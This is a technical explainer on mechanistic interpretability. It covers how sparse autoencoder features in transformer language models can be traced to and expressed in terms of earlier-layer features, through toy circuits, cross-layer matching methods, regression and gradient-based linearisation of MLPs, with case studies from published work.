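# How Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Computed from Earlier Layers

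## What a feature is and what it means to explain its computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A feature is one direction in that dictionary together with an activation, a number that is zero on most inputs. Researchers can usually label a feature, for example as "Arabic script" or "negation", by looking at the texts on which it is active.

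A label of this kind describes when the feature is active, but not how the language model computed the activation from earlier layers. To explain that computation, we pick a feature, called the target feature, and try to express its activation in terms of upstream features, which are features at earlier points in the network. Ideally, the result is a formula short enough to read.

### The parts of a transformer

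The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. For each token position, the model keeps a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this additive structure. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another, so multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Because virtual weights are computed from the model's weights alone, they are the same for every prompt.

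Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including that one. It then linearly transforms the vectors from those positions and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. The head computes the weights nonlinearly, but with the weights held constant, the rest of the head is linear.

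An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix U to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function σ to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix V:

MLP(x) = V σ(U x)

The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GeLU, a smooth function with a similar shape. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

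Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer, rescaling the vector to a standard size. Apart from the variable scale, this step is linear and merges into the neighbouring weights, so Elhage and Nanda's team left it out of their equations. An exact formula would have to include the scale, which depends on the whole vector, so each upstream feature slightly changes the effect of all the others.

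### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons in language models mostly have no single meaning, although they would otherwise be the most convenient units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then cannot all have their own neurons, or even directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. One network had only two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. It stored only the two most important when the features were active all the time,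 but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose each feature i has a value fᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the network stores the sum of all fᵢwᵢ. Projecting this sum onto wᵢ returns fᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the case of three directions in a plane at 120° to each other, where each pair has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active with value t, the three projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

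So superposition works well only when features are rarely active at the same time, and it needs a nonlinear decoder. Shi's team also analyze two independent features that share a single dimension, each active with probability p. A ReLU decoder recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. They therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

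In a trained language model nobody knows the features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large sample of activations, on the assumption that only a few are active at once. In the form that Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, use, it takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f

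and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one feature. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of that vector with x, plus a bias. The ReLU turns this into the activation by setting negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x by adding up the decoder vectors (the columns of D), each multiplied by its feature's activation. In the loss, the squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of all activations, multiplied by a constant λ, penalises using many features at high values. Bricken's group used nearly the same set-up, but subtracted an extra bias from the input and added it back to the output. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and produced dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

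A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. The decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, whereas the encoder vector must also correct for interference from features with overlapping directions. How a feature arises depends on its own encoder vector and the decoder vectors of the upstream features.

Researchers attach SAEs at several places. Bricken's group attached theirs to the neurons inside an MLP layer. Others use the residual stream itself: *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a 2024 dictionary of around 34 million features that covered only the residual stream in the middle of the model, partly because of the computational cost. Ge's team trained SAEs on every component of GPT-2 that adds something to the residual stream, namely the token embedding, each attention output and each MLP output. With such a set one can write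 the residual stream at any point as

x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε + p

where the sum runs over the features of all upstream dictionaries, dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, p encodes the token's position in the text, and ε is the error term, the part of the activations that the dictionaries fail to reproduce.

Where a sparse autoencoder is attached determines what we have to explain about a target feature. If it is attached to an MLP's output, we have to explain what that one MLP does with its input. If it is attached to the residual stream, the feature's activation may come from any earlier layer or from several of them.

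### When a feature fires, what it causes, and how it is computed

Most published work on SAE features is about when they fire and what effects they have. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the methods for explaining features into input-based methods, which look for what a feature's activating inputs have in common, and output-based methods, which look at how the feature affects the model's predictions.

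Bricken's group studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. The correlation between the feature and a simple statistical test for Arabic script is 0.74 across 40 million tokens. The feature raises the probability of tokens that help to spell Arabic characters, and when the researchers set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. These results are good evidence about when the feature fires and what it causes, though the group says it chose this feature and a few others for close study because they were easy to analyse.

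None of this tells us how the model computed the feature. The model might have learned a long list of Arabic tokens one by one, or it might combine a general signal for non-Latin text with something that excludes Hebrew and Cyrillic. Either way, the feature would have the same label and downstream effects, but the two mechanisms would probably fail on different inputs. Bricken and his co-authors set three criteria for a useful dictionary: we can interpret when each feature is active, we can interpret its effects on later layers, and the features together account for much of what the layer does. None of these requires explaining how a feature is formed. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that dictionary methods only describe which features are present, without showing how they are formed or what they do downstream.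 They are right that these methods don't show how features are formed, but the claim about downstream effects seems too strong given the Arabic-script experiments.

Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which is another reason not to read too much into a good label. They also grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that some information about the feature is present in the activations. A claim near the top is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. The highest level is an account of the mechanism that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Anyone explaining how a feature is computed has to aim for that level, because the explanation amounts to a claim about what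 the target would do if the upstream features were different.

### What a closed-form explanation has to provide

"Closed-form explanation" has no settled definition for SAE features. A workable definition is an explicit formula, short enough to read, that gives a target feature's activation from upstream features on all inputs of a stated kind.

Merely asking for an explicit formula would be asking for nothing, because the network already is one. Take a target feature in the output of an MLP layer, and write the MLP's input as a sum of upstream features. Leaving normalisation aside, the activation of the target is exactly

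ReLU( Σₖ cₖ σ( Σᵢ gₖᵢ fᵢ + rₖ ) + b )

Here k indexes the neurons and i indexes the upstream features. The coefficient gₖᵢ is the virtual weight from upstream feature i to neuron k, cₖ is the weight from neuron k to the target feature, and rₖ is the total input to neuron k from outside the dictionary. The formula is correct, but it has too many terms to be an explanation. Even for a layer of 512 neurons and an upstream dictionary of 4,096 features, both small by present standards, it contains about 2.1 million of the coefficients gₖᵢ.

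What people want in addition comes to roughly this:

- The formula should use upstream features that themselves have a meaning. A formula in terms of neurons or raw vector entries only moves the problem back a step.
- It should be input-independent, with the same coefficients for every prompt, so that it makes predictions about text nobody has tried.
- It should be short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a way to measure this for SAE-based explanations of activations, by counting the bits needed to describe the active features. One can count the bits of a formula in the same way, and at 8 bits per coefficient the formula above comes to about 17 million.
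- It should be accurate, including on the inputs where the target is active. That qualification matters because features are so sparse. From the figures for the Arabic-script feature it follows that it is active on at most 0.16% of tokens, so the formula "always zero" would be right more than 99.8% of the time.
- It should come with an account of what it omits: the upstream features it drops, the error term, and the inputs for which nobody has checked it.

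### A toy case

A small example meets all of these demands. Let a and b be two upstream features that take only the values 0 and 1. Feature a, "negation", is on when the current word is something like "not". Feature b, "negative sentiment", is on when the text so far makes a negative word likely. A single neuron computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), and the target feature's only input is this neuron, with weight 1.

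| a (negation) | b (negative sentiment) | 2a + 2b − 3 | Neuron after ReLU | Target feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target is on only when both upstream features, a and b, are on. "Target = a AND b" is a complete closed-form explanation, and so is the product ab. Both are short, use meaningful upstream features, and are exact on all four possible inputs.

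The example is a simplified version of a circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Their target feature is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and it makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Upstream features for negation and for negative sentiment interact strongly, but neither kind has much effect alone, so the circuit behaves approximately like an AND gate. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their model uses a special kind of MLP without a separate nonlinearity for each neuron, so the ReLU neuron in the toy example was invented for illustration.

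Small changes to the toy case bring the demands into conflict. First, real activations are not limited to 0 and 1. If a and b are both 0.75, the neuron outputs 0, while the product ab is about 0.56. If a is 2 and b is 0, the neuron outputs 1, while the product is 0. So the product, or the AND, explains the neuron only when the inputs are 0 or 1. One can either restrict the claim to such inputs or use the neuron's own formula, which is correct for all inputs but slightly harder to read. For one neuron that formula is barely harder to read, but for several hundred, using their own formulas means giving up on a short explanation.

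Interference from other features creates a trade-off between a formula's length and its accuracy. Suppose that many other upstream features have directions that overlap slightly with the neuron's input weights, and each adds 0.5 to the neuron's input when it is on. With a on, b off and three of these others on, the neuron receives 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the target fires even though there is no negative sentiment. A formula has to list all the small contributors to cover such cases. Leaving them out keeps it readable but sometimes makes it wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often three or more of them are on together with a.

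Meaningful upstream features can make a formula longer too. A dictionary may well contain no single feature for negation. If it has four features for different negation words and five for different kinds of negative sentiment, the product ab becomes twenty products, one for each pair. Merging the four negation features into one variable would shorten the formula but hide any differences in how strongly each one acts.

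An explanation that isn't input-independent can be correct on one input and wrong on another. On the one input where both features are on, the neuron's output equals 2a + 2b − 3, a simple linear expression in which both features contribute equally. On the empty input, the same expression gives −3, but the correct output is 0.

### Why the MLP is the obstacle

Width alone would not make an MLP hard to explain. If the function σ were absent, the sum over neurons in the exact formula would collapse:

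Σₖ cₖ Σᵢ gₖᵢ fᵢ = Σᵢ (Σₖ cₖ gₖᵢ) fᵢ

The bracket on the right is a single number for each upstream feature. For 512 neurons and 4,096 upstream features, 2.1 million coefficients would shrink to 4,096, and one could sort them by size and pick out the largest. Attention is tractable for more or less the same reason, once the attention weights are held constant. With σ in place, the sum doesn't reduce to one coefficient per upstream feature, because the effect of an upstream feature on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs at the time. Elhage and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper on transformer circuits that the activation function prevented them from treating MLP layers as they had treated attention, and they called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

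SAE features generally depend on many neurons, as expected under superposition, so they are harder to explain than features in the toy case, which depend on only one or two. This is true even of the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues selected as an easy case. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. These coefficients describe the feature's direction, so they give only a rough indication of how many neurons its encoder vector draws on. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

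Twenty-seven neurons are already too many to handle case by case. A ReLU neuron is either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes linearly, so each pattern of on and off neurons gives a linear formula for the target's pre-activation. The toy case has one neuron and therefore two patterns, and only one of the four inputs in its table turns the neuron on. With 27 neurons, there are up to 2²⁷ patterns, or about 134 million. Far fewer may occur in ordinary text, which leaves some hope for short formulas, but we can't tell from the weights alone which ones occur.

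According to Ge and colleagues, upstream features therefore have no fixed connection to a feature in the MLP output, only connections that can be approximated for small changes around a given input. To address this, they replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active imitation of it. Pearce and colleagues instead change the language model's architecture so that each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, and the layer can be described exactly in terms of pairs of inputs.

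This obstacle is more serious for some features than for others. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* examines SAE features before and after the MLP in Pythia-70M and finds that a large fraction of the later features can be modelled as linear functions of the earlier ones, despite the nonlinearity in between. A good linear fit on sampled text is weaker evidence than a derivation from the weights, and Pythia-70M is a very small model, with about 70 million parameters. But if the result holds more widely, many features in the dictionary have simple formulas, and it makes sense to check whether the MLP does anything substantial for a given target feature before trying to analyse its neurons.

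## Checking whether a feature is carried over or newly computed

Before looking for a formula, we should check whether the target feature is new at its layer. The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so when an SAE finds a feature after layer 9, the model may have computed it in layer 3. In that case, we should look for the formula at layer 3 instead.

Suppose the target belongs to an SAE on the residual stream after some layer, with encoder vector e and bias b. If x is the stream before the layer, and a and m are the outputs of its attention and MLP, the target's pre-activation is exactly

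e·x + e·a + e·m + b

If e·x + b alone comes close to the total, the feature was already present. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) measures the MLP's part by encoding the stream with and without m and taking the difference in the target's activation. The split applies to one input at a time and doesn't identify an upstream feature, which researchers usually find by comparing dictionaries from different layers.

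### Comparing decoder vectors

The comparison that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors, which requires only the SAE weights. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors from different layers can be compared because all layers write to the same residual stream, though the model may gradually change how it uses that space.

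Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used a similar measure on Gemma 2, a Google language model. They paired every feature in one layer with exactly one in the next, minimising the total squared distance between decoder vectors. Because activations grow with depth, they first rescaled each vector by its feature's activation threshold. They then had another language model compare the labels of each pair. It rated almost no pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, and the share of matching pairs began to rise only after layer 10. One-to-one pairing also gives every feature a partner, including new ones.

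Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. For each target feature they looked for the closest decoder vector in the residual stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output, and interpreted the similarities as follows:

| Best match in the earlier residual stream | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
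|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Existing feature, modified by the layer |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity gives no answer |

Repeating the step layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of a feature's history. One graph for Gemma 2 2B starts from a particle-physics feature in layer 24 and traces it back through earlier layers. The layer 7 feature in this graph has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 to its best match in the earlier residual stream, a feature about dark matter. Laptev's team count the layer 7 feature as an existing feature that the MLP modified, but with a similarity of only 0.3 it could also be called new. Their cut-offs between high and low similarity vary by layer, so the categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests.

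Laptev and colleagues tested the scheme on texts from four datasets, recording which of a target's three best matches were active at the same time as the target. The largest group was "From nowhere", in which none of the three was active. In the later layers of Gemma, more features came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Few appeared to come from attention, but attention matches were much more common in a Llama model with a different set of SAEs. The researchers suspect that they had not trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough. The same feature could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so assigning each feature a single origin is a simplification.

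High similarity is reasonable evidence of a connection, but low similarity is weak evidence against one. Droste and colleagues studied triples consisting of a feature in the stream before an MLP, a feature in the MLP's output, and a target in the stream afterwards. They ranked triples by

E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]

divided by the target's standard deviation. Here t is the target's activation, and the conditions mean that the stream feature s, the MLP feature u, or both are active. A high score means that s and u together predict the target better than their separate effects would suggest. The team then subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output, an intervention known as ablation, and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

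In one layer of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5%) passed this test. Among triples whose MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the target, 70.2% passed. But in 88.0% of the strong triples, both upstream features had similarities below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. In Gemma-3-4B, where the team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, 53.6% of the strong ones had both similarities below 0.7.

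The 88% figure probably overstates the problem because it counts triples, and the same MLP feature and target can appear in many triples with different stream features. The test for a strong effect may also be too easy to pass. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, always at activation 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a 6% change in its activation would count as strong. Even so, searching by cosine similarity clearly misses many real influences, as we should expect when an MLP combines several inputs into something new.

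High similarity can also mislead, because decoder vectors alone don't determine when a feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited how well SAE features match known features and found that similarity correlated with causal effect (r = 0.657), but with exceptions. One SAE feature had a similarity of 0.92 to its matched known feature but never fired when that feature was present. Even in the better of the two SAEs, 2 of 22 matches had similarities above 0.9999 and no causal effect.

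### Correlating activations

One can instead run the model on text and see which features fire together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens of text. They briefly tried cosine similarity as well, but the early results were not promising. For every pair of features in adjacent layers they computed four measures:

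- Pearson correlation, the strength of the linear relationship between the two activations.
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency, how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity, how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

For the last three, a feature counted as active at 20% or more of its maximum activation.

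Balcells and his co-authors treated a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this cut-off by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing. A feature for words about panic, for example, continues from layer 0 to layer 5 and beyond, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer by this criterion, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers.

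A feature without a match is not necessarily new, because the SAE in the neighbouring layer may have missed it or split it into several narrower features. To test the first possibility, the team checked whether features that disappeared were still present in the next layer's error term. They found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged with others.

They also looked for later features that resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonia. The team describes this as an approximate AND. A layer-1 feature for the word "Life" is an example of an approximate OR, because it almost always fires when either of two layer-0 features does. One responds to organisations with "Life" in their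 name, and the other to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

These results establish only half of each logical relationship. High necessity means that whenever the target is active, both upstream features are too. An AND also requires the target to fire whenever both upstream features do, as in the last row of the toy table, and necessity doesn't measure that. For an OR, high sufficiency for two upstream features doesn't rule out that the target also fires when both are off. Both gates are better treated as hypotheses to be checked on all combinations of the inputs.

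Rare features make such checks difficult. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer.

### One dictionary for all layers

Features would not need to be matched between layers if every layer shared a dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each vector as a separate training example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

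For any one token, a feature was mostly active at a single layer, but that layer differed between tokens. This was measured by treating each feature's activation as a distribution over layers and computing its variance. Over 10 million tokens, the variance within a typical feature was 54% to 88% of the total variance across all features, depending on the model, so most features were not tied to a particular depth. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's overall variance.

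This seems to conflict with the idea that the residual stream preserves information. One possible reason is that the stream's coordinates change from layer to layer. Lawson's team tried to correct for this by applying a separate learned linear transformation at each layer, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The SAE's design may also contribute. It kept only the 32 largest activations at each layer and token, so a feature can become inactive because others are stronger, even though its direction is still present in the stream.

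### Predicting later activations by regression

Pairwise comparisons miss a later feature that depends on several earlier features at once. A regression can account for this because it uses the whole earlier activation. The simplest version is an affine map, which predicts the later activation h′ as A h + c, where h is the earlier activation and the matrix A and constant vector c are chosen to make the prediction as close as possible.

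In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train dictionaries. They fit an affine map between selected layers and train the later SAE only on the residual, h′ − A h − c, so that it doesn't use features to represent what the earlier layer predicts. To reconstruct the original activation, they add the prediction back. They compared these residualised SAEs with ordinary ones on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B, with 65,536 features per layer.

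The affine maps explained a large fraction of the variance in later layers, though less in Gemma as the distance between layers grew. On Pythia, the residualised SAEs reconstructed less of the original variance than ordinary SAEs (78.0–86.4% against 82.3–90.2%), but their decoder vectors overlapped less. In Gemma, using residualised SAEs to replace all selected layers in one pass increased the model's prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, roughly half the increase with ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when both kinds were limited to few features per token. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better at removing a misleading attribute without damaging useful information.

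The residual helps explain features because it removes the part that a linear formula covers. However, the removed part can include new computation as well as copied features. If an MLP computes 2a − b from two upstream features, the affine map can absorb that computation, and the residualised SAE won't contain it. The residual does include whatever attention brought in from other token positions, because the map takes only the current position as input. It also keeps any nonlinear function of the earlier activation, which is the part that makes MLPs hard to explain.

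Regression can also work on features directly. The 2023 Pythia-70M experiment mentioned earlier did this for five layers. For each feature in the MLP's output, the researchers compared the squared error of a linear map from the features before the MLP with that of a small neural network with one hidden layer, after dividing both errors by the size of the layer's activations. They counted a feature as linear if the linear map was worse by less than 0.001. By this measure, 78% of features were linear in layer 1, 96% in layer 2, 97% in layer 3, 98% in layer 4 and 99.1% in layer 5.

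Some of the resulting formulas are easy to read. One output feature in layer 1 is approximately

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for the activation of a feature that fires on it. Another is 0.68 times a feature for words like "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for such words shortly after a quotation. The researchers read this as "said" without a preceding quotation, although the subtraction reaches zero only if the second feature is more than three times as active as the first.

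The percentages are less convincing, because the threshold is lenient for features that seldom fire. For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, with a normalised activation of 3, predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of 9/10,000, or 0.0009. A linear map that never detected this feature would therefore pass, even if the neural network predicted it perfectly. In layer 4, the average loss at the end of training was about 0.0038 before normalisation, or 0.0003 after dividing by the layer's norm of 13, which is less than a third of the permitted difference. Features that both maps predict badly also pass.

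The researchers called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. A fairer test would compare the error with each feature's variance, or measure the error only on tokens where the feature is active. Always predicting zero would fail either test. Without such a test, we can't tell how many of the 99.1% in layer 5 have a good linear formula, though the worked examples suggest that some do.

### Why a match is not a mechanism

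None of these methods distinguishes copying from a shared cause. Suppose the model uses the current token's embedding to compute feature a in layer 2 and, independently, feature t in layer 3, and both are 1 on the token "not" and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is 1, the regression t = a is exact, and their decoder vectors may well be similar because they represent the same thing. But if we set a to zero on "not", t stays at 1, whereas it would fall to zero if the model had copied a forward through the residual stream.

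The Pythia-70M experiment contains a likely example. The researchers also tried to predict features in attention outputs from features at the same token position, and many seemed linearly predictable. Attention mostly brings in information from other positions, so the predictions may have succeeded partly because the features used to make them reflect the same surrounding text. Leniency towards rare features could have helped here too.

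To tell whether a feature is carried over or newly computed, we have to intervene. Balcells and colleagues set individual upstream features to zero, keeping the SAE's error term unchanged, and measured the effect on features in the next layer. Pairs with higher similarity tended to show larger effects, but the relationship was weak. Laptev and colleagues removed the matched upstream features and checked whether the target switched off. Removing the closest match by cosine similarity worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. If a target had active matches both in the earlier stream and in the layer's own output, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

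Ablating one feature at a time can also miss real causes. If two upstream features are each enough to activate the target, removing only one has no effect. Such duplicates occur. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two features for producing plural verbs, in the same layer, that were active together in every context. If a target stays active after its best match is removed, it may be newly computed, or it may be a copy with a second source. Removing all the similar upstream features at once helps distinguish these cases.

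## Approximating the MLP linearly around one input

If interventions suggest that an MLP computes the target feature itself, we need to describe that computation without listing hundreds of neurons. One option is linearisation, which replaces the MLP with its gradient at one input. A smooth function is almost a straight line over a small enough range. With this approximation, the sum over neurons reduces to one coefficient per upstream feature, as in a layer without the function σ.

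In January 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda applied this idea to SAE features in a two-week research sprint. They used a one-layer and a two-layer GeLU model, both trained on web text and Python code. Each model has a 512-dimensional residual stream, with 1,024 neurons and eight attention heads per layer. The SAEs have 16,384 features. The team called the results preliminary.

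### From the target back to the residual stream

The procedure starts from one token in one text, usually a token on which the target is strongly active. Let x₀ be the MLP's input at that token and e the target's encoder vector. Leaving out the bias, the target's pre-activation is e·MLP(x), which I will call its raw score. The gradient of the raw score at x₀ is

v = Σₖ cₖ σ′(uₖ·x₀) uₖ

Here uₖ contains the input weights of neuron k, cₖ is the weight from neuron k to the target, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. With ReLU the slope is 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for those that are off. The result v is a direction in the residual stream, and near x₀ the raw score is approximately

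e·MLP(x₀) + v·(x − x₀)

Because the residual stream is a sum, v·x splits into a separate contribution from each earlier component. The team looked at three kinds:

- **Token embeddings.** The dot product of v with every token's embedding gives a score for each of the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. The team call this de-embedding. It estimates how strongly each token would push the target up through the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the MLP without passing through attention.
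- **Attention heads.** A head adds αₛAxₛ to the stream for each source position s, where αₛ is the attention weight and A is the head's combined weight matrix. The contribution from that position is therefore αₛ(v·Axₛ). One can also de-embed the direction Aᵀv to see which tokens would push the target up if the head attended to them.
- **Upstream features.** The dot product v·dᵢ, where dᵢ is a decoder vector from an earlier SAE, is the coefficient of upstream feature i. Multiplying it by the feature's activation gives the attribution on that input.

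Once we have v, de-embedding uses only the model's weights, so the team describes the method as largely input-independent. But v comes from one input, and its coefficients apply to other inputs only if the gradient is similar there.

### The toy case

The neuron in the toy case computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3). At (1, 1), where both features are on, the gradient is (2, 2). Each feature gets an attribution of 2, and the constant −3 brings the total to 1, the correct output. At (1, 0), the neuron is off and the gradient is (0, 0), so both features get an attribution of 0, even though turning b on would activate the target. GeLU is slightly worse because its slope at −1 is about −0.08. The gradient at (1, 0) becomes about (−0.17, −0.17), which makes both features look weakly inhibitory.

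Starting from a strongly active example avoids this problem, but the approximation made at (1, 1) gives −3 instead of 0 at (0, 0). With a single neuron this error is harmless, because the target's own ReLU turns −3 into 0. But suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(c) from a third upstream feature c, and the target adds the two neurons' outputs. When only c is on, the target's activation is 1. An approximation made with all three features on gives −3 + 1 = −2, so the first neuron's error makes the target appear to be off.

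The gradient alone also can't distinguish an AND from an OR. A neuron that computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 1) fires when either feature is on, and its gradient at (1, 1) is also (2, 2). Only the constant differs, and a ranked list of tokens or features omits it.

### Freezing the normalisation

We also have to decide whether to differentiate through the normalisation before the MLP, which, apart from linear operations, divides x by its length |x|. Let w be the gradient with respect to the normalised vector. Differentiating through the division gives

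(w − (w·x̂)x̂) / |x|

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of w that points along the current residual stream, because making x longer without turning it has no effect after normalisation. If the target fires precisely because the stream points along w, this removes the part we are interested in. The remaining vector is at right angles to x, so the contributions of all components add up to zero, however active the target is.

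Freezing the normalisation means treating |x| as a constant, so the gradient is w/|x|. The team recommend this, especially in small models, where a single token's embedding makes up much of the residual stream. For a feature that fires on "is" after "it", freezing the normalisation put "is" at the top of the de-embedding. Differentiating through it put mostly unrelated tokens at the top, although "Is" came second.

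Their own comparison with ablation gives less support to the recommendation. They set the embedding or the attention output to zero in 200 strongly activating examples and in another 200 spread over the range of activations, then compared the change in the target with the attribution. For the same "it is" feature, attributions with frozen normalisation failed completely, while those that differentiated through it correlated highly with the ablation effects. Differentiating also worked better for one of the other four features. Freezing worked better for two, at least on one set of examples, and for the last the choice made little difference. One possible reason is that removing a large component also changes |x|, which freezing ignores. It seems safer to compute both versions and treat the attributions with caution when the two differ.

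### Five features

The team had no strict rule for choosing features, but never dropped one after starting to study it, so the five case studies include the disappointing results.

The first feature seemed to fire only on `('`, a bracket and quotation mark that often appear together in code. De-embedding ranked this token first, but it also gave a high score to ह, a Hindi character. When the researchers put ह into a prompt, the feature fired on it, though less strongly. They couldn't have predicted this from the texts with the highest activations. They couldn't tell whether the feature has a second meaning or whether the response to ह is an unwanted side effect. They suspected that the two tokens might have similar embeddings, but other tokens are more similar to `('` and don't activate the feature.

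This is a good result for the method, because a prediction made from the weights was correct on unfamiliar text. Other predictions for the same feature failed. Two attention heads seemed to supply the code context by picking up opening quotation marks, closing brackets and similar tokens. For one of them, the highest-scoring token was "Illustration", which had no apparent effect in the first prompts tested. For the other, a plain quotation mark scored highly but contributed little on a real example. De-embedding shows only what a head would contribute if it attended to a token, and this head hardly attended to the quotation mark. Its attention score was 51.15, compared with 63.86 for a quotation mark followed by a colon. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the second token got over 300,000 times as much weight.

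In outline, the direct path for the "it is" feature responds to "is", and one head responds to a preceding "it". A second head's top-ranked tokens include fragments such as "stitial" and "undes", which look like noise but do raise the activation. "Then it is" gave an activation of 1.390, while replacing "then" with "stitial" gave 1.521 and replacing it with "undes" gave 1.626. The full stop ranked only 9,097th for this head, yet putting one before "It is" raised the activation from 1.820 to 1.903.

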